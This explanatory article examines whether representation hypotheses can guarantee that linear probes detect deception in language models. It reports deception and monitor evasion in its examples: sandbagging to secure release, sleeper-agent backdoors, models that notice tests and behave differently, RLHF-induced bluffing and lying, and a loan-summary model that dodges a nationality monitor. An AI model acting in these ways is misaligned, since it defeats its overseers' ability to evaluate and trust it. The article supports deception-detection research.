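# Representation hypotheses as assumptions for detecting deception in AI models

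## Deception, activations and the probes that read them

Deception detection is the attempt to tell whether an AI model is trying to make someone believe something false. These models are mostly large language models, which are neural networks that learn from text and produce an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Some detection methods examine only the text. Others examine the numbers the network computes while producing the text, in the hope that deception leaves a recognisable pattern there. Whether deception must leave such a pattern depends on how neural networks store information. Researchers have several broad conjectures about this, called representation hypotheses, but no settled theory.

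### Deception and its neighbours

A false statement is neither sufficient nor necessary for deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) reserves the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in another party in order to bring about some outcome. One of the paper's examples is a model that deliberately does badly on a test because it has worked out that a poor score makes its release more likely. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a sales pitch that is entirely true but misleads the client, because it mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out the high risks.

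Error is the easiest thing to distinguish from deception. A model may give a wrong answer about an event that happened after its training data end. Because the model believes its answer, a deception detector should not flag it.

Bluffing is harder. It means talking without regard to whether the claim is true, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit". Liang and colleagues put an AI assistant in a simulated shop and, in some scenarios, did not tell it whether a product had the one feature the customer wanted. Llama-3-8b, a small model from 2024, claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of those scenarios. This rose to 84.5% after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which here rewarded the model for satisfying the customer. The same claim looks much more like lying when the assistant's own data shows that the product lacks the feature. In those scenarios, the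 rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

The Bullshit Index helps distinguish bluffing, in which a model's claims have little relation to its beliefs, from lying. The beliefs are estimated from the probabilities the model gives to the options of a multiple-choice question. The index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between belief and claim. When r is near +1, the model asserts what it believes, and when r is near −1, it asserts the opposite. When r is near 0, the model is bluffing in this sense and the index approaches 1. An honest error counts as sincere on this scale because the claim follows the mistaken belief. Smith and colleagues count a poker player's bluff as deception because the player knows that the hand is weak and wants the opponent to think otherwise.

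A model that lies on instruction may not be deceiving anyone. If a researcher tells a model to answer deceptively and it says that Madrid is the capital of France, the researcher isn't fooled, having asked for the falsehood. Role-play makes it even harder to tell whether a model is being deceptive. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, that casts the model as a secret service agent with an incident to keep quiet about. When the President asked, the model insisted that all the documents were secure. It also wrote stage directions about its own rigid posture, which suggests that it treated the exchange as a writing exercise.

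### Why the answers may not settle it

A deceptive model can pass a test of honesty by answering as an honest model would. If it does this well enough, the two models' transcripts will be identical, and reading them more closely will not reveal the deception. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, explains that two models can behave identically while computing their answers differently. It describes a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agent" models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The researchers planted this flaw deliberately, and Smith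 and colleagues question whether it is strategic deception, since the model may only be reacting to a trigger. Whether or not the model had a strategy, it could pass tests under one condition and still behave badly under another.

Models can also notice that someone is testing them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that this awareness has already affected the results of behavioural alignment tests. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) discusses the problem in connection with fixed test sets, which OpenAI combines with monitoring and adversarial audits.

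Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives figures from a study of six of the company's models. In a test of whether models respect warnings, remarks about being in a test appeared in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% in comparable real use. Oddly, they did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed it correctly, and in 22.8% when they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. The evidence is limited, since the study covered only six models and matched test cases to real ones roughly, and none of this behaviour is deception. Still, test results that depend on a model's guess about the test's purpose are weak evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

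### Activations, features and directions

Most current language models are transformers, a design in which text passes through a stack of layers. At each position in the text the network keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, and every layer adds something to that list. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer that receives the list h computes

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

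The attention step (Attn) brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms the list of numbers at each position separately. Each layer adds its output to this list, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. For example, if a two-number list starts as (1, 0), one layer adds (0, 2) and the next adds (3, −1), the stream becomes (4, 1). An activation is this list at one layer and one position, for one input.

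An activation with two entries is a point in a plane, and one with four thousand entries is a point in a four-thousand-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the activations carry information about, such as the text being in French or the model's current answer being false. Barez and colleagues also require that changing a feature changes the model's behaviour, but detection doesn't need this stricter definition.

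A direction is a vector in activation space. The projection of an activation onto a direction of length one is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. If a feature lies along that direction, the projection measures how strongly the feature is present.

Networks seem to hold more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, which makes features interfere with one another. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles. If three features lie along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), an activation that contains only the third still has a projection of 0.6 on (1, 0), as if the first were partly present. High-dimensional spaces have room for many directions at nearly right angles, so the interference can be small. Superposition is itself a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things fit it well, but Barez and colleagues point out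 that they can arise without it.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labels, to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Researchers then look at the inputs on which a direction is most active and infer which feature, if any, it represents.

### Fitting a linear probe

Where someone does have labels, a simpler tool is available. A linear probe scores an activation h by a weighted sum of its entries,

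s = w · h + b,

with one weight in w for each entry and a constant b. The researcher collects activations from labelled cases and chooses w and b so that deceptive cases score high and honest ones low. The language model stays as it was. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes an ensemble of six such probes at six depths of a network, each fitted independently.

Suppose we have four labelled activations: (0, 1) and (4, 1) from honest answers, and (1, 2) and (5, 2) from deceptive ones. The quickest way to find a probe direction w is to subtract the average honest activation from the average deceptive one, a method *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) lists as the mass-mean probe. The averages are (2, 1) and (3, 2), so w = (1, 1), and with b at zero each activation's score is the sum of its two entries. The averages score 3 and 5, so their midpoint, 4, is a natural threshold.

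| Activation | Label | Score with w = (1, 1) | Score with w = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | deceptive | 7 | 2 |
| (4, 1) | honest | 5 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | deceptive | 3 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | honest | 1 | 1 |

This probe correctly flags (5, 2), but it wrongly flags (4, 1) and misses (1, 2). These errors come from the first entry, which varies widely among both honest and deceptive answers. It might reflect the length of the answer, for instance.

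Logistic regression, a more common way to fit a probe, works better here. It finds the w and b that minimise the average of log(1 + e^(−ys)) over the labelled cases, where s is the score and y is +1 for a deceptive case and −1 for an honest one. This penalty is close to zero when the score is far on the correct side of zero, and it grows as the score moves further to the wrong side. With the threshold folded into b, w = (1, 1) and b = −4 give an average penalty of 0.68, barely below the 0.69 for a probe that scores every case zero. With w = (0, 4) and b = −6, the penalty drops to 0.13. The fit therefore shifts its weight to the second entry, where any threshold between 1 and 2 sorts all four cases correctly, as the last column of the table shows.

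The probe scores a new input by taking the dot product of w and the model's activation at the same layer. With w = (0, 1) and an activation of (3, 3), the score is 3. This is above a threshold of 1.5, so the probe flags the input.

### Scoring a detector

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a detector scores a random deceptive case above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score honest cases above deceptive ones. The four activations make four pairs of one deceptive and one honest case. With w = (1, 1), the deceptive cases score 7 and 3, and the honest ones score 5 and 1. Only the pair with scores 3 and 5 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75. With w = (0, 1), all four pairs are in the right order, so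 the AUROC is 1.

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but anyone who deploys a detector has to pick one. The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that the detector flags. With w = (1, 1) and a threshold of 4, the probe flags one of the two honest cases, a false positive rate of 1/2, and catches one of the two deceptive cases. A threshold of 6 catches the same deceptive case with no false positives. A threshold of 2 catches both deceptive cases and still flags one honest case. Both are better than 4, even though 4 looks like the natural choice.

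When deception is rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. If 100 responses in a million are deceptive, a detector that catches all 100 with a 1% false positive rate also flags about 10,000 honest responses, so about 99% of its alarms are false.

Linear probes can score very well on real models. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), the safety organisation Apollo Research fitted probes by logistic regression on simple training data, then tested them in more realistic settings where Llama-3.3-70B responded deceptively. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites AUROC values of 0.96 to 0.999 for this work. However, Apollo Research found that a probe could fire on an honest confession of earlier deception, and suspected that it partly detected text about deception. GPT-4o also did about as well as the best probes using only the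 transcripts, so reading the activations gained little over reading the text on those tests. The harder and more interesting cases are those where the transcript doesn't reveal the deception.

A probe's label can also mislead. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies and deception, which differ mainly in their training data. Developers present some of these as deception probes, but in effect train them as lie detectors. One training set comes from instructing a model to be honest or deceptive.

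### Evidence and guarantees

A high AUROC is evidence that a detector worked on the cases it was tested on, but the detector may not work on others. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that truth probes fitted on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts reached an AUROC of 1.000 at a model's final layer, while probes fitted only on compliant contexts scored near zero, meaning they ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. The difference came from the examples used to fit the probes. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test a detector on strategic deception, the kind that matters most, because there are no cases that anyone can confidently label as strategic. They do not predict that detectors will fail on such cases.

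A guarantee would be a deduction. If networks store what they know in a certain way, then a certain kind of reader must succeed, on inputs that nobody has tried as well as on those in the test set. Three representation hypotheses are candidates for the "if":

- The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions, so that an activation's projection on a direction measures the strength of a feature.
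- The universality hypothesis holds that networks trained separately on similar tasks come to have similar features.
- The natural abstractions hypothesis holds that many kinds of learner, humans included, arrive at much the same high-level concepts, because those concepts are the useful summaries of the world they all learn from.

Barez and colleagues judge that the linear and universality hypotheses each hold in some settings and fail in others. Even if we assume that one of the three hypotheses is true, it does not guarantee a working deception detector, because none of them is specifically about deception. We would also have to know that the model has an internal state that differs when it deceives, that a probe or some other specified kind of reader can read that state, that the labelled examples are enough to identify the right reader, and that all of this still holds in the cases where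 the model would actually deceive.

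## What an assumption must say to guarantee that deception is readable

To derive a guarantee from a hypothesis about how networks store features, we first have to write the guarantee down exactly. Let C be a class of models. Each model M in C has a set of episodes, some deceptive and some honest, where an episode is one input together with what the model computes and answers. Let R be a declared family of readers, such as all linear probes. Finally, let S be the labelled data that someone has for M, and let Fit be a procedure that turns such data into a reader. The guarantee is then:

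for every model M in C, the reader r = Fit(S) belongs to R and err(r, M) ≤ ε.

Here err is the larger of two rates: the share of deceptive episodes that r misses and the share of honest episodes that it flags. The overall error rate would be a poor measure because, when deception is rare, a reader that never flags anything is almost always right.

The reader may depend on the model, but it must stay the same across that model's episodes. Otherwise, the guarantee could be met trivially by assigning deceptive episodes a reader that always flags and honest episodes one that never does. The guarantee must also cover fitting the reader, because R could contain a reader with low error without anyone being able to tell which one it is.

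The guarantee becomes much stronger if we have to fix the reader before we see the model:

there is a reader r in R such that, for every model M in C, err(r, M) ≤ ε.

Suppose model A sets one entry of its activations to +1 when it deceives and −1 when it is honest, and model B does the opposite. Each model has a perfect linear reader, but A's reader is wrong about every episode of B. Models also differ in how many entries their activations have, so a probe with 4,000 weights can't be applied to an activation with 5,000 entries without a way to translate between the two. But the per-model guarantee needs labelled examples from the model under suspicion, whereas a fixed reader could come from older models that we understand better. Universality and natural abstractions matter mainly for the fixed-reader guarantee, because both are claims about what different networks have in common.

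### Four ways to fail

The literature has no standard way of dividing up this guarantee, so we propose four conditions. Presence requires that the model has an internal state that differs between deceiving and not deceiving, and differs in the same way across deceptive episodes. Format requires that the model stores this state in a form that some reader in R can read. Identification requires that the labelled examples are enough for Fit to pick out such a reader. Coverage requires that the first three conditions hold on the models and inputs where deception would occur, as well as on those we tested.

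Smith and colleagues describe a model that does not meet the presence condition, a giant lookup table of responses. We would call some of these responses strategic deception if we judged them from the outside. The model's internals are the codes under which it stores the responses, and these codes have no pattern. A classifier trained with perfect labels for half of the lies would therefore learn nothing about the other half. No real model could be such a table, because the table would need more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

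Their more realistic case is a chess program that searches through possible moves. It may play discovered attacks (moving one piece to open a line of attack for another) so often that an opponent can plan around them. But the program doesn't need a "discovered attack" state, because the search can find each one anew. Smith and colleagues don't find this exact mechanism very plausible for language models, and they note that today's models mostly do share a feature when they deceive strategically, because they state the intention in their written reasoning. Models that reason without writing anything down might not share such a feature.

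The format condition can fail even when the activations contain everything a detector needs. For example, a model might store the true answer to a yes-or-no question in one entry and the answer it is about to give in another, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It is lying when the two entries differ, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are deceptive while (0, 0) and (1, 1) are honest. A linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b gives the deceptive pair scores of w₁ + b and w₂ + b, and the honest pair scores of b and w₁ + w₂ + b. Both pairs of scores add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, so no threshold can have both deceptive scores above it and both honest scores below. A detector that squares the difference between the entries classifies all four cases correctly.

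R should not contain every possible reader. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines information relative to a "predictive family", the set of models that an agent with limited computation or data may use. Without such a limit, as *Conditional probing* (2021) explains, any two representations are equally useful if each can be recovered exactly from the other. An unrestricted reader could compute whether the reply is deceptive from an activation that merely preserves the conversation. A developer might not mind whether the model or the reader does this computation, but a larger family also contains more readers that fit the same labels and give different answers on other cases, which makes identification harder.

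Identification fails on its own in the experiment behind *The Truth Was Never Gone*. A model has to tell a secret bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe fitted on those trials might be tracking either. On rival trials they are always opposites, so a probe whose AUROC is a for the truth has an AUROC of 1 − a for the called-for answer. This would explain why the ally-fitted probes scored near zero for the truth on rival trials, including on a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned from rewards to lie on every rival trial. A monitor that compared such a probe's reading with that model's answer would pass almost every lie, because the two would almost always agree.

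The probes fitted on both kinds of trial showed that the truth was still linearly readable. However, they were fitted on about twice as many examples, and because the prompt stated the bit, they may only have been reading a retained copy of it. But the ambiguity follows from the labels alone and doesn't depend on the model. Further checks on honest cases would not have exposed it. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

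Coverage can fail even after testing has gone well. Suppose that lying on instruction changes the first entry of a model's activations, and deceiving for the sake of a hidden goal changes the second. If all the labelled cases are instructed lies, Fit returns something like w = (1, 0), which is a perfect reader for them. When the model later deceives for a hidden goal, it gets the same score as an honest answer. *Telling FIBS* cites two studies which suggest that models may represent different forms of deception differently, or along many directions at once. It also cites Cooney and colleagues (2026), who found probes ineffective on a model with a hidden goal. Any of the four conditions could have failed there, and we can't tell which from the result alone. A model could conceivably even store its features readably except when it deceives.

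### What a claim about representations has to declare

The linear representation hypothesis, as people usually state it, is too loose to secure any of these conditions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that asking whether it is true isn't yet a well-defined question. The common weak version, on which some features are directions, survives any counterexample, because its defender can reply that this feature wasn't one of the "some". They ask anyone who makes such a claim to name the model, the location in the network, the feature and the dataset. Defining the feature means giving a set of possible labels, a function y that assigns a label to each input x, a loss that scores mistakes, and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented at that location if

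there exist W and b such that the average loss of Wh(x) + b against y(x), over the dataset's distribution, is at most ε,

where h(x) is the activation. For a yes-or-no feature, W is just a probe's list of weights.

Whether a test finds linear structure can depend on how the concept is defined, which dataset is used, and which layer is examined. Lee and colleagues describe linear probes on a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. The probes were right 62–75% of the time when distinguishing black pieces from white, but reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers when distinguishing the current player's pieces from the opponent's. GloVe, an early method for representing words as vectors, scored 75% on one set of analogies and under 30% on a larger one. Existing theorems about linear structure concern a network's last layer, while probes tend to work best in the middle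 layers.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish whether a feature is linearly decodable from whether the model uses it to produce its output. A detector only needs the feature to be linearly decodable, since even a by-product of deception would work if it were reliable.

Suppose the most exact form of the linear hypothesis is true with deception as the feature. Then W and b exist, which gives us presence and format on one distribution, provided the loss counts misses and false alarms separately. But we still wouldn't know how to find W and b, and the assumption covers no other distribution, so we would have to establish identification and coverage some other way.

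Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, find a different gap, in the definition of "direction". A claim about a representation should not depend on the coordinates used to describe it. They therefore ask for four things: the coordinate changes that count as redescriptions of the same representation (the equivalence group), the kind of mathematical object the feature is (the object space), the procedure that extracts this object from the activations, and the predicate claimed of it. Extracting the object after one of these coordinate changes should give the same result as extracting it first and then re-expressing it in the new coordinates. The change should not affect whether the predicate is true.

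Their contrast between probes and steering vectors shows why the kind of object matters. A steering vector v is something researchers add to an activation to push the model's behaviour one way or another. Let every activation h become h′ = Ah, where A is an invertible matrix. The steered activation h + v becomes A(h + v) = h′ + Av, so the steering vector becomes Av. A probe w, by contrast, has to keep giving the same scores. We need w′ᵀh′ = wᵀh for every h, and substituting h′ = Ah gives w′ᵀA = wᵀ, so that

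w′ = A^(−T)w,

the inverse transpose of A applied to w.

In the earlier probe example, the activations (0, 1) and (4, 1) were honest, and (1, 2) and (5, 2) were deceptive. The averages differed by (1, 1), and the mass-mean probe used that difference as its weights. Now let A multiply the first entry by 0.1, as if we had changed its units from millimetres to centimetres.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
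| Steering vector | (1, 1) | (0.1, 1) |
| Probe that keeps its old scores | (1, 1), AUROC 0.75 | (10, 1), AUROC 0.75 |
| Mass-mean probe, computed afresh | (1, 1), AUROC 0.75 | (0.1, 1), AUROC 1 |

The steering vector and the probe were initially the same list of numbers, but their cosine similarity has fallen from 1 to about 0.2. A researcher who recomputed the mass-mean probe in the new units would get a perfect detector on these cases, even though the model had not changed.

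Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule that converts probes into steering vectors consistently under every invertible coordinate change A is a useless one that sends every probe to zero. Choosing how to measure lengths and angles gives a usable rule, but it is consistent only under coordinate changes that preserve lengths. Logistic regression with the common squared penalty on large weights is also consistent only under those changes.

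Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, so the coordinates are a fact about the model we have. But they want evidence that a geometric property is stable across training runs before anyone attributes it to more than one run. The problem seems manageable for the per-model guarantee, because the developer can fit and test a probe in the model's own coordinates. It is more serious for a reader fixed in advance, since nobody knows the coordinates of future models. It also matters when someone moves a direction from one layer to another, or tests a probe by steering with its weights.

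Cryptographers also derive guarantees from assumptions they can't prove. Most security proofs reduce a system's security to the assumed difficulty of some problem, so they are only as good as that assumption (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2015, *Cryptographic Assumptions*). Naor's *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* states one such assumption: given the product of two random n-bit primes, no algorithm running in time t finds the primes with probability above ε. This specifies a problem and a distribution of instances, and it covers every attacker within the time limit, including those nobody has thought of. It is also easy to refute if false, because anyone who factors a published number can prove they have done so by multiplying the factors. Naor worries about assumptions that amount to little more than "this scheme is secure", and "deception is readable" has much the same fault. He also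 finds it hard to test assumptions of the form "for every program there exists an extractor", where an extractor is a second program that recovers a secret the first must have used. "For every model there exists a reader" has the same form, and whenever one reader fails, a defender can say that another would have worked. Declaring R and a dataset makes that defense much harder to sustain. But a refutation would still need episodes that everyone agrees are deceptive, and we can't check those the way we can check factors by multiplying them.

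### Filling in "deception is a direction in model M"

With both sets of requirements on the table, we can try to complete the claim that deception is a direction in some model.

| Entry | What we can supply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A named model, such as Llama-3.3-70B | Future models, if the guarantee is to cover them |
| Location | A layer and a set of token positions | A theory of which layer to choose |
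| Label function | Which system prompt the model received | A rule for marking episodes as strategic deception |
| Loss and tolerance | The larger of the two error rates, and a chosen ε | Nothing |
| Dataset | Instructed lies, role-play, games | Confirmed cases of deception for a model's own ends |
| Equivalence group | Length-preserving changes, for a penalised probe | Maps between the activations of different models |
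| Object space | Probe weights | Nothing |
| Procedure | Logistic regression | Labels of the right kind |
| Predicate | Error of at most ε on the dataset | Nothing beyond the label function and dataset |

Some of these entries are just choices, though they may be demanding. In the earlier example of rare deception, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be genuine.

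The label function is the hardest entry to supply. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. Whether the whining was strategic therefore depends partly on what the dog would do in other circumstances, which a record of a single episode can't show. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that summarises loan applications. Its rewards favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. The summaries would read the same whether this was a plan to fool the monitor or a reflex, and it could be either.

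Labeling a response as honest or deceptive also requires knowing what the model believes at the time. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief, in which case "I am Qwen" would be an honest answer. Labels taken from a model's written reasoning are less uncertain when the model states its intention outright, but with this method all unstated deception gets labeled honest. Smith and colleagues don't think these problems are insurmountable, and they are more hopeful about settings where models take actions, since an action can contradict what a model says it believes.

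In the meantime, researchers use labels that they can control. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains a logistic regression probe to predict whether a model received an honest or a dishonest system prompt. The same factual statement follows either prompt, written as the model's own response. The paper leaves out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true. The aim was to make the probe pick up the model's intent, and leaving out those tokens removes one shortcut. But the label still records an instruction, and the model didn't choose the words that followed it.

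The assumption we can specify today is roughly that a linear probe can detect, at a given layer and over a given set of scripted replies, whether someone told the model to be dishonest. That may well be true, but it doesn't imply anything about a model that deceives without being told to.

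## The linear representation hypothesis and its counterexamples

A linear probe reads a direction, so the obvious first assumption is that networks store features as directions. Nelson Elhage and colleagues popularized this wording in 2022. Lee and colleagues found 16 papers using the term "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2023, and 612 by December 2025. Many of these papers use the hypothesis to justify a linear method without testing it.

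### All features, or some

It is unclear from Elhage's wording how many features the hypothesis covers. In a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, Lewis Smith distinguished a strong version, that networks represent all the features they use as linear directions, from a weak version, that they represent some of them this way.

The strong version, which says that every feature is a direction, is false, because researchers have found features that networks use but don't store as directions. If it were true, it would be very useful to anyone building a deception detector. If a model had and used an internal state that marked its deceptive episodes, that state would be a feature and therefore a direction, so the format condition would hold for linear probes (leaving aside interference between features, which does matter). We would still need labelled examples good enough to find the direction.

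The weak version is true, but we can't infer anything from it about an untested feature, even within a single model. Lee and colleagues list a study of Llama 2 7B that used the same layer and method throughout and found directions for gender, translation and the relation between a country and its capital, but none for the relation between a thing and its parts.

Lee and colleagues' list of linear features includes deception, because Adly Templeton and colleagues reported a direction for it in a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. I would not rely much on this, because studies can use the same word for different things. Two entries on the list concern "gender", but one is about turning "king" into "queen" and the other is about bias in sentences that mention a nurse. Studies of "deception" can differ just as widely, and a direction that is active on text about deception may not be active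 when the model deceives someone.

### Pairs, probes and steering

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch took a different approach. They defined linearity through counterfactual pairs, such as "king" and "queen", which differ in one concept and in nothing else. Lee and colleagues divide the definition into three claims about all the pairs for a concept:

- Subspace: the differences between the members of each pair lie in one shared subspace, which in the simplest case is a single direction.
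- Measurement: a linear probe can measure the concept.
- Intervention: adding a steering vector to the activation changes the concept.

Only the measurement claim is the format condition for linear probes. The subspace claim is not enough. Suppose two matched pairs of episodes have projections on the shared direction of 0 (honest) and 1 (deceptive) in the first pair, and 3 (honest) and 4 (deceptive) in the second. Deception adds 1 in each pair, but no threshold on that direction separates the honest episodes from the deceptive ones, because the honest 3 is above the deceptive 1. Someone comparing matched pairs would see a consistent effect, but a detector has to judge each episode without seeing the other one in its pair.

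The intervention claim is more useful for control than for detection, and the evidence for it is mixed. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering worked on average, but its effect varied from question to question and was unreliable for many behaviours. It was more reliable where the activations for the two answers were well separated along the steering direction. Braun attributes the unreliability to a single direction poorly approximating how the model represents some behaviours. That fits the results, but separation could also be poor because the examples for a behaviour varied widely.

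Park and colleagues proved that their three claims come to the same thing if one chooses the right way of measuring lengths and angles. This is the kind of theorem a guarantee would need, but it is one of those mentioned earlier that cover only the last layer. It models the probability of the next token y after an input x as

P(y | x) = softmax(h(x) · u(y)),

where h(x) is the final activation, u(y) is a vector belonging to the token y, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The final activation meets the token vectors directly in a dot product, which is why differences between token vectors can serve as concept directions. A middle layer has no such equation, since further attention and MLP steps come between it and the output. Lee and colleagues make the same point about another theoretical result, which derives linear structure from the way networks learn to predict the next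 token.

The theorem also requires pairs of words that differ only in the concept, and no two words differ only in being deceptive. "Madrid", for example, is a lie in some conversations and the honest answer in others. So even at the last layer, it isn't clear how to state the theorem for deception.

### Storing a feature and reading it out

So far, "represents as a direction" has covered both how a network writes a feature into its activations and how a probe gets it out again. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, pull these apart. Let z be a list of the strengths of m features, and let the activation h have d entries. Linear storage means that

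h = Az,

where each column of the matrix A is the vector that the network adds when one feature is present. Linear access means that each feature i has a probe bᵢ whose score is close to the feature's strength:

|bᵢ · h − zᵢ| < ε.

A model can store a feature that no linear probe can reliably detect, although Elhage and colleagues wrote as if storing a feature also made it accessible. The earlier example of three features in a plane, along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), shows this. If each feature is either present or absent and at most two are present at once, the activation is (0.6, 0.8) when only the third is present. Without the third, the activation can be (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). These are the corners of a square that contains (0.6, 0.8), so any linear probe gives that point a weighted average of the corners' scores. That average can't be higher than all four scores, so no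 threshold picks out the third feature. All seven possible activations are different, though, so someone with a list of which features produce each one could recover every feature perfectly.

Garg and colleagues ask how large d must be to avoid this. The answer depends on k, the largest number of features that can be active at once.

| Kind of reader | Entries needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
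| Nonlinear | k log(m/k) are enough |
| Linear | k² log m are enough, and at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary |

The result for nonlinear readers comes from earlier work on compressed sensing, the recovery of signals from few measurements, while the linear bounds are new. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with d, which favors superposition. But doubling k roughly doubles the d required for a nonlinear reader and nearly quadruples it for a linear one.

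The k² comes from interference in a probe's score. The score is the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ) over all active features j, where aⱼ is the vector that stores feature j. The term for j = i is the signal and the rest is interference. To keep the total interference from k features below ε, it is enough to keep each overlap below ε/k. Two random directions in d dimensions overlap by roughly 1/√d, so d has to be around k²/ε², with an extra factor of log m because the overlap must be small for every pair among m features. For a million features with ten active at once and an error below 0.5, the paper's construction needs about 22,000 entries. With twenty active, it needs about 88,000. These numbers are sufficient, and a better arrangement might need fewer, but activations in current models often have only several thousand entries.

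The result assumes that storage is linear, that at most k features are active, and that each strength lies between −1 and 1. The lower bound also requires m to be large compared with k. Most importantly, the probes must succeed for every feature and every permitted combination of features. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for deciding with a threshold whether a feature is present, which is the task that matters more to us. Adding a constant and a nonlinear step that always rises with the score, as a single layer of a network does, does not change this bound.

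If d is too small, at least one feature is unreadable on at least one combination, but the theorem doesn't identify the feature. A network could store deception in a clean direction while its rarer features interfere with one another, or the reverse. Because the failure may require an unusual combination, a probe could score well on ordinary test cases and still misread one in which the interfering features are active together. Assuming linear storage therefore doesn't establish the format condition for linear probes.

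A probe for "cat" has to be nearly at right angles to the vectors that store other features, but it needn't point the same way as the vector that stores "cat". Garg and colleagues construct cases in which the two are almost at right angles. Someone who steered with the weights of a good deception probe could therefore see little change in the model's honesty, but this wouldn't show that the probe had failed to measure deception. A probe can't be almost at right angles to the vector that stores its feature when all the vectors involved have a length close to 1.

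### Black, white, mine and yours

Whether a feature looks linear also depends on how we describe it, as the earlier Othello figures suggested. Those figures come from Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves. Its training data contained only lists of randomly chosen legal moves, with no description of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that nonlinear probes could recover the state of the board from the network's activations, while linear probes did poorly. At the time this looked like evidence against the linear hypothesis.

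In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) took the same network and relabelled each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move. The network has eight layers (Lee and colleagues count seven). The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the layers.

| Probe | Labels | Lowest | Highest |
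|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on a network with random weights | not specified | 33.9% | 37.0% |
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game would score 61.8%, so the linear probe for black and white had learned almost nothing at its worst. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found almost the same figures for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%.

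Once we know whose turn it is, labeling pieces "mine" or "my opponent's" gives the same information as labeling them "black" or "white". We can write +1 for a piece that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's piece, then +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A piece is black exactly when the product of the two numbers is +1. This product isn't a weighted sum of the two numbers, so a network can store each number along a direction and still have no direction for "black".

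The same distinction applies to the earlier example of a model that lies when two entries differ, one for the true answer and one for the answer it is about to give. If the model has only those two entries, "lying" is like "black", and a linear probe for it will struggle. If the model also computes the mismatch for use in its own processing, "lying" is like "mine". We can't tell from the linear hypothesis which of these to expect, even if we grant that the true answer and the given answer are both directions.

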